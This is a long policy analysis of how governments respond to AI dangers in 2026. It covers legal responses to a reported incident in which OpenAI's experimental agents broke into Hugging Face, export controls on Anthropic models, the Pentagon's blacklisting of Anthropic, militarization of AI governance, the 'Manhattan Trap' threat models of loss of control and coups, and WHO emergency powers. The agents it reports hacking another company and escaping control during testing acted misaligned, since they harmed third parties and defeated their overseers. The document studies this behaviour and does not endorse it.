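Federal prosecutors would have had difficulty with the case anyway. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires them to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and no OpenAI employee had asked the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's computer crime unit for cybersecurity, said he would not consider such a charge under current law, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specializes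 in AI governance, disagreed in part. He thinks a company can say once that it didn't know its agents would do this, but not after several incidents. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, might treat such hacks as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, but that too would stretch an existing law.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The harm was the same as in an ordinary crime, but the law required a person with a guilty mind.

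In Congress, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and demanded OpenAI's internal communications and technical records by 1 October. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that his letter cited the existential risk of AI. The letter drew on recent warnings from inside the industry, including one from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Hawley's language was extremely alarming, but the measure he took was a request for documents.

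Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration in October asking for standards for keeping agents inside test environments and for much wider independent testing. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy would test the models, while the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's research agency could help develop cyberdefence tools. Federal testing was still voluntary then, according to Johnson (2026) in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

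### The secrets belonged to the company

Access to intelligence would probably have helped little in July, because OpenAI held the most important information. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Its president, Chris Painter, told Congress that OpenAI tightly controls who may examine its unreleased models, and that nondisclosure agreements prevent researchers from discussing parts of their work. Hawley complained that the outside investigators had seen too little of what led to the attack.

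California struggled to get information from OpenAI even with subpoenas. In the complaint, Bonta accuses the company of answering them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did admit to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that might have stayed private without the state's inquiry. But Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

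When a danger begins inside a private laboratory, the power to make the company answer questions may matter more than a security clearance. After the incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute on AI law, similarly said that voluntary reports had proven insufficient. He called for mandatory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and well-defined ways for the government to respond, all "in place before the next major incident".

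Each body described the July incident as something it could handle. Bonta described it as negligence and deception, and the Commission as possibly a failed risk assessment. Federal prosecutors could find no criminal intent and so had no obvious case. Bigo's argument predicts this, although he was writing about security professionals and these officials were mostly civilian lawyers. Bureaucracies in general seem to define problems by the tools they have. The officials may not even think this way, since lawyers have to describe events in the terms of their statutes, whatever they privately believe.

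### How Commerce took two models off the market

The federal government had used a much stronger measure a month before the Hugging Face incident. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced AI models. It asked companies to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. It also set up a clearinghouse for AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to work together on software flaws. Both arrangements were voluntary, and the order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that a compulsory permit would have needed a statute, and the order invoked none.

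Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more powerful model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models. A company that serves the public can't easily check every user's nationality, so a ban on foreigners may in practice block everyone. Both models became available again on 1 July.

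Export controls normally govern the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. They can also apply inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that this rule is a strained fit for a chatbot, because the answers a model might give a foreign user do not exist until somebody asks for them. The Commerce Department's export office has said that such potential access is not a release of technology. The department could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

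On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stratfor, which sells geopolitical analysis, thought such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, so a measure meant to protect national security could also weaken it. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

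Critics who agree on little else described the framework as a licensing system. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open one because a company that loses under informal pressure has no decision to dispute. Cato also expects companies that refuse the tests to face retaliation.

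If these critics are right, the administration obtained something close to the compulsory approval it had disclaimed in its own order, without a new law or a declaration. This is closer to an extraordinary measure than anything governments publicly did about Hugging Face, although Commerce used a power it already had. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, objects less to the power than to how the government used it. He calls the action a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, provided there was outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

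Bigo's argument fits this case better than it fits the responses to the July incident, because the tool matched the problem so poorly. The worry was about what the models could do, and an American criminal could presumably misuse them as easily as a foreign one. But the restriction dealt with foreigners because export law does.

### An advisory from three security agencies

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models on a large scale by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Their advisory named an adversary and a hostile activity, so it was threat framing. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, as Reuters later reported, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

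An advisory is a mild measure. It warns American companies and embarrasses the companies it names, but it does not fine anyone or take a product off the market. Still, customers may avoid a company that the US government has accused, and officials may cite the accusation when they propose sanctions. The accused company has no ordinary way to appeal.

### Five responses compared

| Body | Legal basis | Measure | Publicity | Right of appeal |
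|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's attorney general** (civilian) | State laws on unfair competition and public nuisance | Lawsuit over the July incident | Public complaint and court case | OpenAI can defend itself in court and appeal. |
| **European Commission** (civilian) | AI Act | Information requests, with formal investigations possible | Inquiry public, companies' replies not | Companies can challenge decisions and fines in the EU's courts. |
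| **White House and FBI** (political and security) | None publicly invoked | Monitoring of the July incident | Very little | There is no public decision to appeal against. |
| **US Commerce Department** (civilian) | Export controls | Restriction that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June | Effect public, no general standard | Mainly within the department, with limited review by courts |
| **Three US security agencies** | No penalty power used | Advisory accusing six Chinese companies | Public accusation | No ordinary route |

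The civilian bodies in the table have little in common. On openness and appeal, Commerce looks more like the security agencies than like California. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Commerce acted to prevent a harm it feared, while California sued over one that had already happened and so had less need to hurry. California took almost four months to sue, whereas Commerce's restriction began and ended within 19 days.

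### The instrument or the civilian label?

The Commerce Department is a civilian agency that mostly handles trade, statistics, patents and weather forecasts, but its export-control office exists largely to protect national security. From 2001 to 2018, the office's rules depended on a declared national emergency, which presidents renewed every year because the original statute had lapsed. Congress replaced that arrangement with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Judges can still hear some claims, such as that the department violated the Constitution.

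The same department also contains the government's AI testing centre. Both offices are labelled civilian and report to the same secretary, but the testing centre relies on voluntary agreements with companies, while the other office can impose prohibitions. This is fairly good evidence that the civilian label by itself explains little about how an office responds to AI dangers.

The legal instrument explains more than the agency using it, particularly about how public the response is and how easily it can be appealed. California has to prove its case in open court because its statutes work through the courts. If the Pentagon could sue for public nuisance, it would have to do the same. An export-control letter takes effect at once and leaves the recipient few ways to fight it, whichever department sends it.

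The instrument is much worse at explaining why a government acts. According to the Cato Institute, the White House had not previously considered export controls as a tool for this purpose. This and the strained legal fit suggest that officials wanted to stop the models and then found a power that would do it. Commerce also does not appear to have used export controls against OpenAI after July, even though OpenAI's agents had actually broken into another company. That may have an innocent explanation, since the agents were experimental and not on sale, and OpenAI said in August that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research systems. But Rozenshtein points out that Anthropic was already in court over a Pentagon blacklisting when the letter arrived. The choice of target may have had more to do with the administration's relations with the two companies than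 with any statute.

An agency's label is also connected to its legal powers. Legislatures tend to give security offices fast and secretive powers, and regulators slower powers with hearings and appeals. Someone comparing the two kinds of agency across a whole government would therefore find real differences in behaviour, and could easily mistake behaviour required by statute for a result of the agencies' outlook.

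Separating the effect of the institution from that of the instrument would take cases in which different bodies use the same instrument. American export licensing comes close. The Commerce Department sends many licence applications to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and each makes a recommendation on the same facts under the same rules. If Defense recommended refusing AI-related exports far more often than Commerce did, the type of institution would matter even with the law held constant. Similar recommendations would support the instrument as the explanation. The government keeps most of these records confidential, and even full access would leave some doubt, because each department may see it as its job to speak for one side.

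The reverse comparison would keep the same body but change its instrument. Cantwell and Rounds want the Commerce testing centre to write measurable safety standards. If Congress also gave it power to enforce them, with written reasons and a right of appeal, Commerce would have an open alternative to the export-control letter. If the department's decisions on AI then became more predictable, that would support the instrument explanation. If officials kept sending letters, the explanation would have to be their habits or what the White House wanted. Internal records from June would also help, especially if they showed whether anyone considered other powers before choosing export controls.

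Trump has since made an appointment that partly separates expertise from institution. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of White House AI policy (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). The job covers broad domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets largely by making companies disclose information publicly. If he asks AI companies to do the same, his background will look more important than his office. His office may be the better explanation if he prefers classified briefings and unpublished agreements, although the administration had kept its framework secret before he took the job.

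## Would an emergency declaration militarize AI governance?

When President Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of White House AI policy in October 2026, he moved authority toward the intelligence agencies without declaring an emergency. Many people who object to emergency language about AI fear that a declaration would do the same thing on a much larger scale. That fear is easier to test if militarization means something that outsiders can observe, and four things are fairly easy to observe:

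- **Authority:** which body makes the decisions, and who can overrule it.
- **Purpose:** whether officials want AI to be safe and useful, or want to win a military contest.
- **Secrecy:** how much the government keeps from the public, from scientists and from the courts.
- **Money:** which agencies get it, and what they spend it on.

Militarization can change who runs AI governance, what purpose it serves, or both. A civilian agency can build bombs, and a defence ministry can publish safety standards. Neither change requires civilians to lose control of the armed forces. The US defence secretary is a civilian, and a president who handed all AI policy to the Pentagon would still be its commander.

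### Who should own the atom?

At the end of the Second World War, American atomic energy was military on all four measures. The Army had run the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the atomic bomb. Congress had to decide who would take over atomic energy from the Army.

The Army backed the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. It had also helped draft the bill, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, told the House of Representatives that the bill's sweeping powers were necessary and that only government control could prevent misuse. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant gave similar testimony, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

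Many of the project's scientists disagreed. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex's history pages, scientists at Oak Ridge, where the Army had enriched uranium, thought the bill would keep research under military control, and they wanted to exchange information freely again now that the war was over. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable. But the opponents had great prestige. A writer quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* called the men who had built the bomb "awesome creatures". Truman withdrew his support, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill.

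The scientists oversimplified when they presented the choice as one between military and civilian control, because the May-Johnson bill also provided for a commission appointed by the president. But its members would have worked part-time and could have included military officers, and a powerful full-time administrator, who could also have been an officer, would have run daily operations. McMahon wanted five full-time civilian commissioners. According to Atomic Archive, Groves objected to the weak security provisions and low military presence in McMahon's plan, and thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people.

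McMahon's bill became stricter on its way through Congress, partly because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. A section on the "dissemination" of information became a section on its "control". The revised section created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. An idea in this category was secret from the moment somebody had it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Senator Arthur Vandenberg added a Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult on military matters. The committee could take its objections to the service secretaries, who could take them to the president.

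Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's laboratories and factories at the start of 1947. Secrecy became, if anything, more thorough under civilian authority, because a permanent law now required it in peacetime.

The purpose and funding of the American nuclear program hardly changed under the civilian commission. According to figures the government later declassified, the United States had 13 nuclear weapons at the end of 1947, 299 at the end of 1950 and 5,543 at the end of 1957. The country's first full-scale nuclear power station started up in December 1957, so the commission had supplied the material for thousands of bombs before its peaceful mission produced one large power station. The armed forces said how many weapons they needed, and the law required a military officer to head the commission's weapons division.

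The commissioners did sometimes disagree with the military. In 1949 three of the five opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, as did their scientific advisers, but Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950. Civilians also kept custody of the bombs at first, and Truman refused to hand them over when the Pentagon asked in 1948. Transfers began in 1951, during the Korean War, and by the early 1960s the military held most of the stockpile.

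The US nuclear arsenal would probably have grown under any agency once the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, so its growth under civilian control doesn't show that such control is useless. It does show that a law can move authority from generals to civilians while barely changing the purpose of the work.

### Cybersecurity and its two establishments

Cybersecurity is a closer match for AI, because in both fields private companies own most of the systems and the same tools serve criminals, armies and ordinary businesses.

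US policymakers have argued for decades about who should protect civilian computers. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan gave the National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that spies on foreign communications, a leading role in securing sensitive computer systems well beyond the military. Congress objected, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 it made the body now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology responsible for civilian agencies' computer security standards. The institute also houses today's AI testing centre.

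Civilians had the legal authority, but they still relied on the NSA for technical judgment because it had far more expertise. In 2006 the institute approved a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers soon found that the method could contain a hidden weakness, and the institute withdrew it in 2014, after leaked NSA documents had deepened the suspicion.

Three main bodies currently divide the work. The NSA gathers intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Cyber Command, which the Pentagon set up in 2010, carries out military operations in foreign networks and defends military ones. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body that Congress created in 2018, protects the networks of civilian agencies and advises the companies that run power grids, hospitals and banks. CISA can order a civilian federal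 agency to fix a flaw, but it mostly has to persuade private companies.

For the 2025 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for about $14.5 billion for its cyber activities, and the civilian agency CISA asked for about $3 billion. The NSA's budget is secret, but according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the agency requested $10.8 billion for 2013. The comparison overstates the military's role in the field, since much of the Pentagon's money protects its own enormous networks. But for 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA by almost $500 million, and cuts to civilian agencies can shift the balance toward the military even if military spending doesn't grow.

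Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum's 2009 article *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* identifies three habits of argument that are especially strong in cyber security. The first, hypersecuritization, is to describe chains of failure in which one attack brings down the power, then the banks, then the whole society, though nothing on that scale has happened yet. The second is to connect the catastrophe to everyday experience, such as a stolen password, so that it feels plausible and the careless user seems partly responsible for national defence. The third is to present the issue as one for technical experts, which makes a political choice look neutral.

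The last habit, which Hansen and Nissenbaum call technification, is the most relevant to militarization. If only experts can judge a threat, authority tends to go to whoever employs the experts, which in cybersecurity was often the NSA. Most AI experts work for private companies, so technification could strengthen those companies instead.

Cybersecurity has also been under a national emergency since April 2015, when President Barack Obama declared one over malicious cyber activity from abroad. It empowered the Treasury to freeze the property of hackers and their backers. Trump declared another in 2019 over foreign technology in American communications networks, and that one empowered the Commerce Department. Cyber Command existed before either declaration, and its growth owed much more to budgets and presidential directives than to the emergencies.

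### AI on the same four measures

Authority over AI is divided at the end of 2026. The Commerce Department tests models and controls exports, the Treasury restricts investment in China, and AI companies still decide what to build. The clearest shift of authority toward the security agencies is the choice of an intelligence chief to coordinate policy.

Official statements of purpose have gone further. In its 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. One subsection is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Such language is unsurprising from bodies with a security mission, but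 Hegseth's strategy also contained an order about contracts that soon affected the whole industry.

Secrecy has grown in places. For example, the administration has not published its framework for testing models before release. But no American law treats AI research as Restricted Data, and most of the secrecy around advanced models exists because companies want to keep information from competitors.

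AI funding is overwhelmingly private. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which is little by the industry's standards. Within the government, the military dominates AI spending. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, mostly for drones, whereas Congress gave the civilian AI testing institute up to $10 million in 2024.

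As Anthropic learned in 2026, the Pentagon has more influence over AI companies than the size of its contracts suggests, because thousands of military contractors also buy AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms applied, the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these facts as undisputed and is the fullest public account of what followed.

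In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

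On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone who worked with the department. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon was therefore considering treating the company either as a danger to national security or as indispensable to it.

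After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed within days. Congress wrote the underlying law to keep adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems, and the department's first instructions for applying it mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the move unprecedented.

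Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing beforehand, and had misused the statute. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which an official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The day after the designation, the same official told Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

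On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the case about the other law. Reuters reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the military's purchase of AI during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, since it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since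 2018. The case was still open in November.

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to limit what they may do, but nobody elected Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, also raised a practical worry, saying that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the military call them in real time to ask for an exception. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports, which is a reason for the military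 to want a supplier it trusts.

Anthropic responds that it knew the limits of its own product and never claimed a say in military decisions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. In its request for a rehearing, the company argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

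The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because both leave the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, which is all the democratic argument requires. They differ on whether the Pentagon may also call the company a security risk for insisting on its terms. That label functions as a securitizing move because it turns a contract dispute into a question of national security. So far, one court has accepted it and one has not.

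Lin's ruling blocked the wider boycott, but the boycott's possible cost to Anthropic shows how far the Pentagon's influence extends. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company presented evidence, again unrebutted, that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, which other AI companies will have noticed. Hegseth did all this through procurement law, and neither he nor Trump needed to declare an emergency.

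### What a declaration would add

A president who declares a national emergency must name the statutes whose powers he intends to use, and that list is the first place to look for signs of militarization.

Most modern emergency declarations rest on the law Biden used in 2023, which regulates property and transactions with foreigners. The Treasury and Commerce departments usually carry it out. On the four measures, Biden's emergency militarized the policy's purpose, but it gave authority to the Treasury, involved little secrecy and cost little. The two cyber emergencies followed much the same pattern.

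Other statutes directly involve the armed forces. One lets the defence secretary start construction projects that Congress has not approved, if the emergency requires the use of troops. Trump used it in 2019 to take $3.6 billion from other military projects for a wall on the Mexican border. A president could try to pay for data centres on military bases in the same way, though he would have to explain why an AI emergency required troops. Another statute lets the Pentagon call up as many as a million reservists for up to two years, which might be useful after a devastating cyberattack.

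A declaration could also influence judges indirectly. The Washington appeals court gave the military the benefit of the doubt because a conflict was under way, and some judges might do the same for any agency acting under a declared AI emergency. Lin's ruling suggests that others would still ask for evidence.

Whether a declaration would militarize AI governance therefore depends a good deal on its wording. One modelled on Biden's would probably push the aims of AI policy further toward military rivalry but leave most of the authority with civilian departments. One that invoked the construction and reserve statutes would also move authority and money to the military. A president could also give the Pentagon more power over AI companies without declaring an emergency, for example by using the Defense Production Act.

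### The Manhattan trap

The larger fear is that an emergency would lead to a secret national project to build superintelligence, of the kind Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed. Gideon Futerman criticized that proposal in 2024 and then developed a more formal case against it with Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts for the sake of argument what supporters of a race believe: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. The paper argues that, on these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

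One danger, as Futerman had already warned, is war, in which a rival would probably attack data centres and chip factories first. Better security can protect a country's lead in AI by stopping spies from stealing the work, but a rival that can't keep up by spying has more reason to use force.

Another risk is loss of control. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped. The lead would be decisive only if AI improved very fast around that point, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. A race would shorten that time further.

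The last danger, and the one most directly about militarization, is a coup. Whoever controlled such a system would have the same overwhelming advantage at home as abroad. A few officials, officers or executives could use it to seize power, ending democracy in a country that had entered the race to protect democracy from Chinese authoritarianism. Because the project would be hurried and secret, neither the public nor most of Congress would have had a say in how to prevent this.

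Many people think that states will race anyway, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Their illustration uses these payoffs to a state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
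| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is greater than 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back. That is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections that are far from perfect could still support an agreement.

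The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning the race alone. If that value were 9, the state would need to be 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. Leaders who trust their engineers to control the system, and trust themselves to use it well, will assign a high value to winning. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument can't show that such leaders are wrong.

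They also concede that a government might knowingly race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system, but a 20 percent chance that China would build one if they did not. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead. An agreement would have to lower the chance of China building one. They are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites can detect. They admit in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. Companies also now build enormous data centres for ordinary products, and satellites can't show what runs inside them.

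Later work reaches similar conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. But these are all arguments about how states might behave, and no government has yet faced the choice in that form.

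### The case for the security agencies

People who want defence and intelligence bodies more involved argue, with good reason, that these bodies can protect model weights, act fast and handle secret intelligence.

The argument about weights is the most persuasive. A company can't be expected to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service by itself, and the NSA knows how such services work because it runs similar operations against them. Sceptics point out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would let key ideas out and leave rivals close behind. But a rival who learns an idea still has to train a system, which takes money, chips and time, while one who steals the weights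 has the finished product. Protecting the weights is therefore worth more than keeping the research secret, and it interferes less with scientists who want to check one another's work.

Speed is a weaker argument for militarizing AI governance, because civilian bodies can act quickly if they have the legal authority. In June, the Commerce Department got two models off the market within days, and CISA can order civilian agencies to fix a dangerous flaw almost at once.

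Somebody has to be able to read classified intelligence reports that a foreign state has stolen a model or is about to attack with one. That person needs a security clearance but doesn't have to work for the Pentagon. The Atomic Energy Commission employed many civilians with clearances.

Security agencies could therefore provide most of the benefits their defenders promise by serving as advisers and guards while civilians set policy. Their advice could turn into control, as partly happened when the National Institute of Standards and Technology depended on the NSA's cryptographers. A civilian AI agency would need enough of its own experts to recognize when the advice was wrong.

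An emergency declaration could also make AI less safe. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr's observation that military organizations and autocracies judge risk mainly by the harm to the whole group or regime. Democracies also weigh the harm to each person. If defence agencies decided how safe an AI system must be, they might accept dangers to individuals that a civilian regulator would not, reasoning that falling behind China is worse. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon would do this with AI, since it has demanding safety standards for its own equipment.

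### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Hatz lists the usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon is one kind of military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is much harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and progress is faster. No disaster comparable to Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger.

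The role of private companies matters most for militarization. In 1946 the government already owned the bombs, factories and laboratories, so Congress could decide with one law whether the Army or civilians controlled them. The Army has never controlled AI, so militarizing it would mean moving control from private companies to the military through contracts, export rules or compulsion. Companies with money and lawyers could resist at every step, as Anthropic did.

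Secrecy would be harder to impose too. Restricted Data made some sense when few people outside the government knew how to build a bomb or had any reason to learn. Even so, it nearly collapsed in 1979, when the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used public sources, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Researchers in many countries have published machine learning methods for decades, and hospitals, banks and schools use the results. A law that made new AI research secret as soon as it was created would affect far more people than the atomic law did, and they would have much more reason to oppose it.

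Hatz argues that the comparison still offers useful warnings, even where the two technologies differ. In one of the reviewed studies, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe examined early attempts to control atomic technology. They found that secrecy can badly damage a government's own deliberations by excluding informed people, and that it erodes the trust needed to cooperate with a rival. Both problems can arise with secret model weights as well as secret bomb designs.

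## Is a civilian declaring body safer?

People who fear that generals and intelligence chiefs would run an AI emergency often want civilian experts to declare it. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, is a better test of that idea than the civilian commission that took over atomic energy, because declaring emergencies was never the commission's job. The WHO relies on medical and scientific expertise, has no army or police, and has been declaring international emergencies since 2009.

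In *WHO decides on the exception?*, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014) traced how WHO acquired and used its emergency powers. They argue that such powers can reinforce themselves in a health agency much as they do in a national government.

### How WHO got its emergency powers

For decades WHO could do little about an outbreak unless the affected government cooperated. Its rules, the International Health Regulations, covered a short list of diseases such as cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO could issue recommendations only after a government had reported an outbreak, and governments often kept quiet to protect their reputation and trade. In the 1990s WHO's staff proposed extending the rules to any disease that might cause an international emergency. The talks stalled, partly because nobody knew how to write rules for diseases that did not exist yet.

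SARS, a new and often deadly form of pneumonia, appeared in China in November 2002. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, but WHO learned of it from other sources. In March 2003 WHO issued its first global alert, and its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, called SARS a "worldwide health threat". From April WHO advised travellers to postpone trips to the worst-affected places, which eventually included ten areas in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Canada. It also publicly rebuked China for suppressing information.

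WHO had no mandate to issue travel warnings, and it did not normally criticize its members in public. Some scholars think the general purposes in its constitution could justify what it did, but most saw it as a break with the rules. The affected governments protested but also worked to meet WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) points out that WHO needed the most powerful states to accept its actions. They had little reason to object, since the burden fell on China and Canada and everyone else was better protected.

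SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774 before the outbreak ended in 2003. WHO had taken exceptional powers without permission that year, but most governments considered its response a success, which broke the deadlock over the rules. In 2005 the member states adopted new regulations that made those powers permanent and covered all potential threats to international health. The director-general can now declare a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. An emergency committee gives advice, but the director-general picks its members from a list of experts and makes the final decision.

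### Swine flu in 2009

WHO first used the new power in response to swine flu. By mid-April 2009 Mexico had confirmed more than 60 deaths, and the virus seemed to kill unusually many young adults. Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency on 25 April. WHO kept the names of her advisers secret, except for the committee chair's, to protect them from outside influence.

On 11 June Chan announced a pandemic. WHO's criteria had included "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" until early May, when WHO removed this from its website without public discussion. After that, a disease only had to spread around the world to qualify. Twenty-two European governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if there was a pandemic, and the announcement directly activated eleven of those contracts. WHO also recommended that countries order vaccines and antiviral drugs. Most wealthy states did so, which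 reduced the supply for poorer states, who could not afford to order them.

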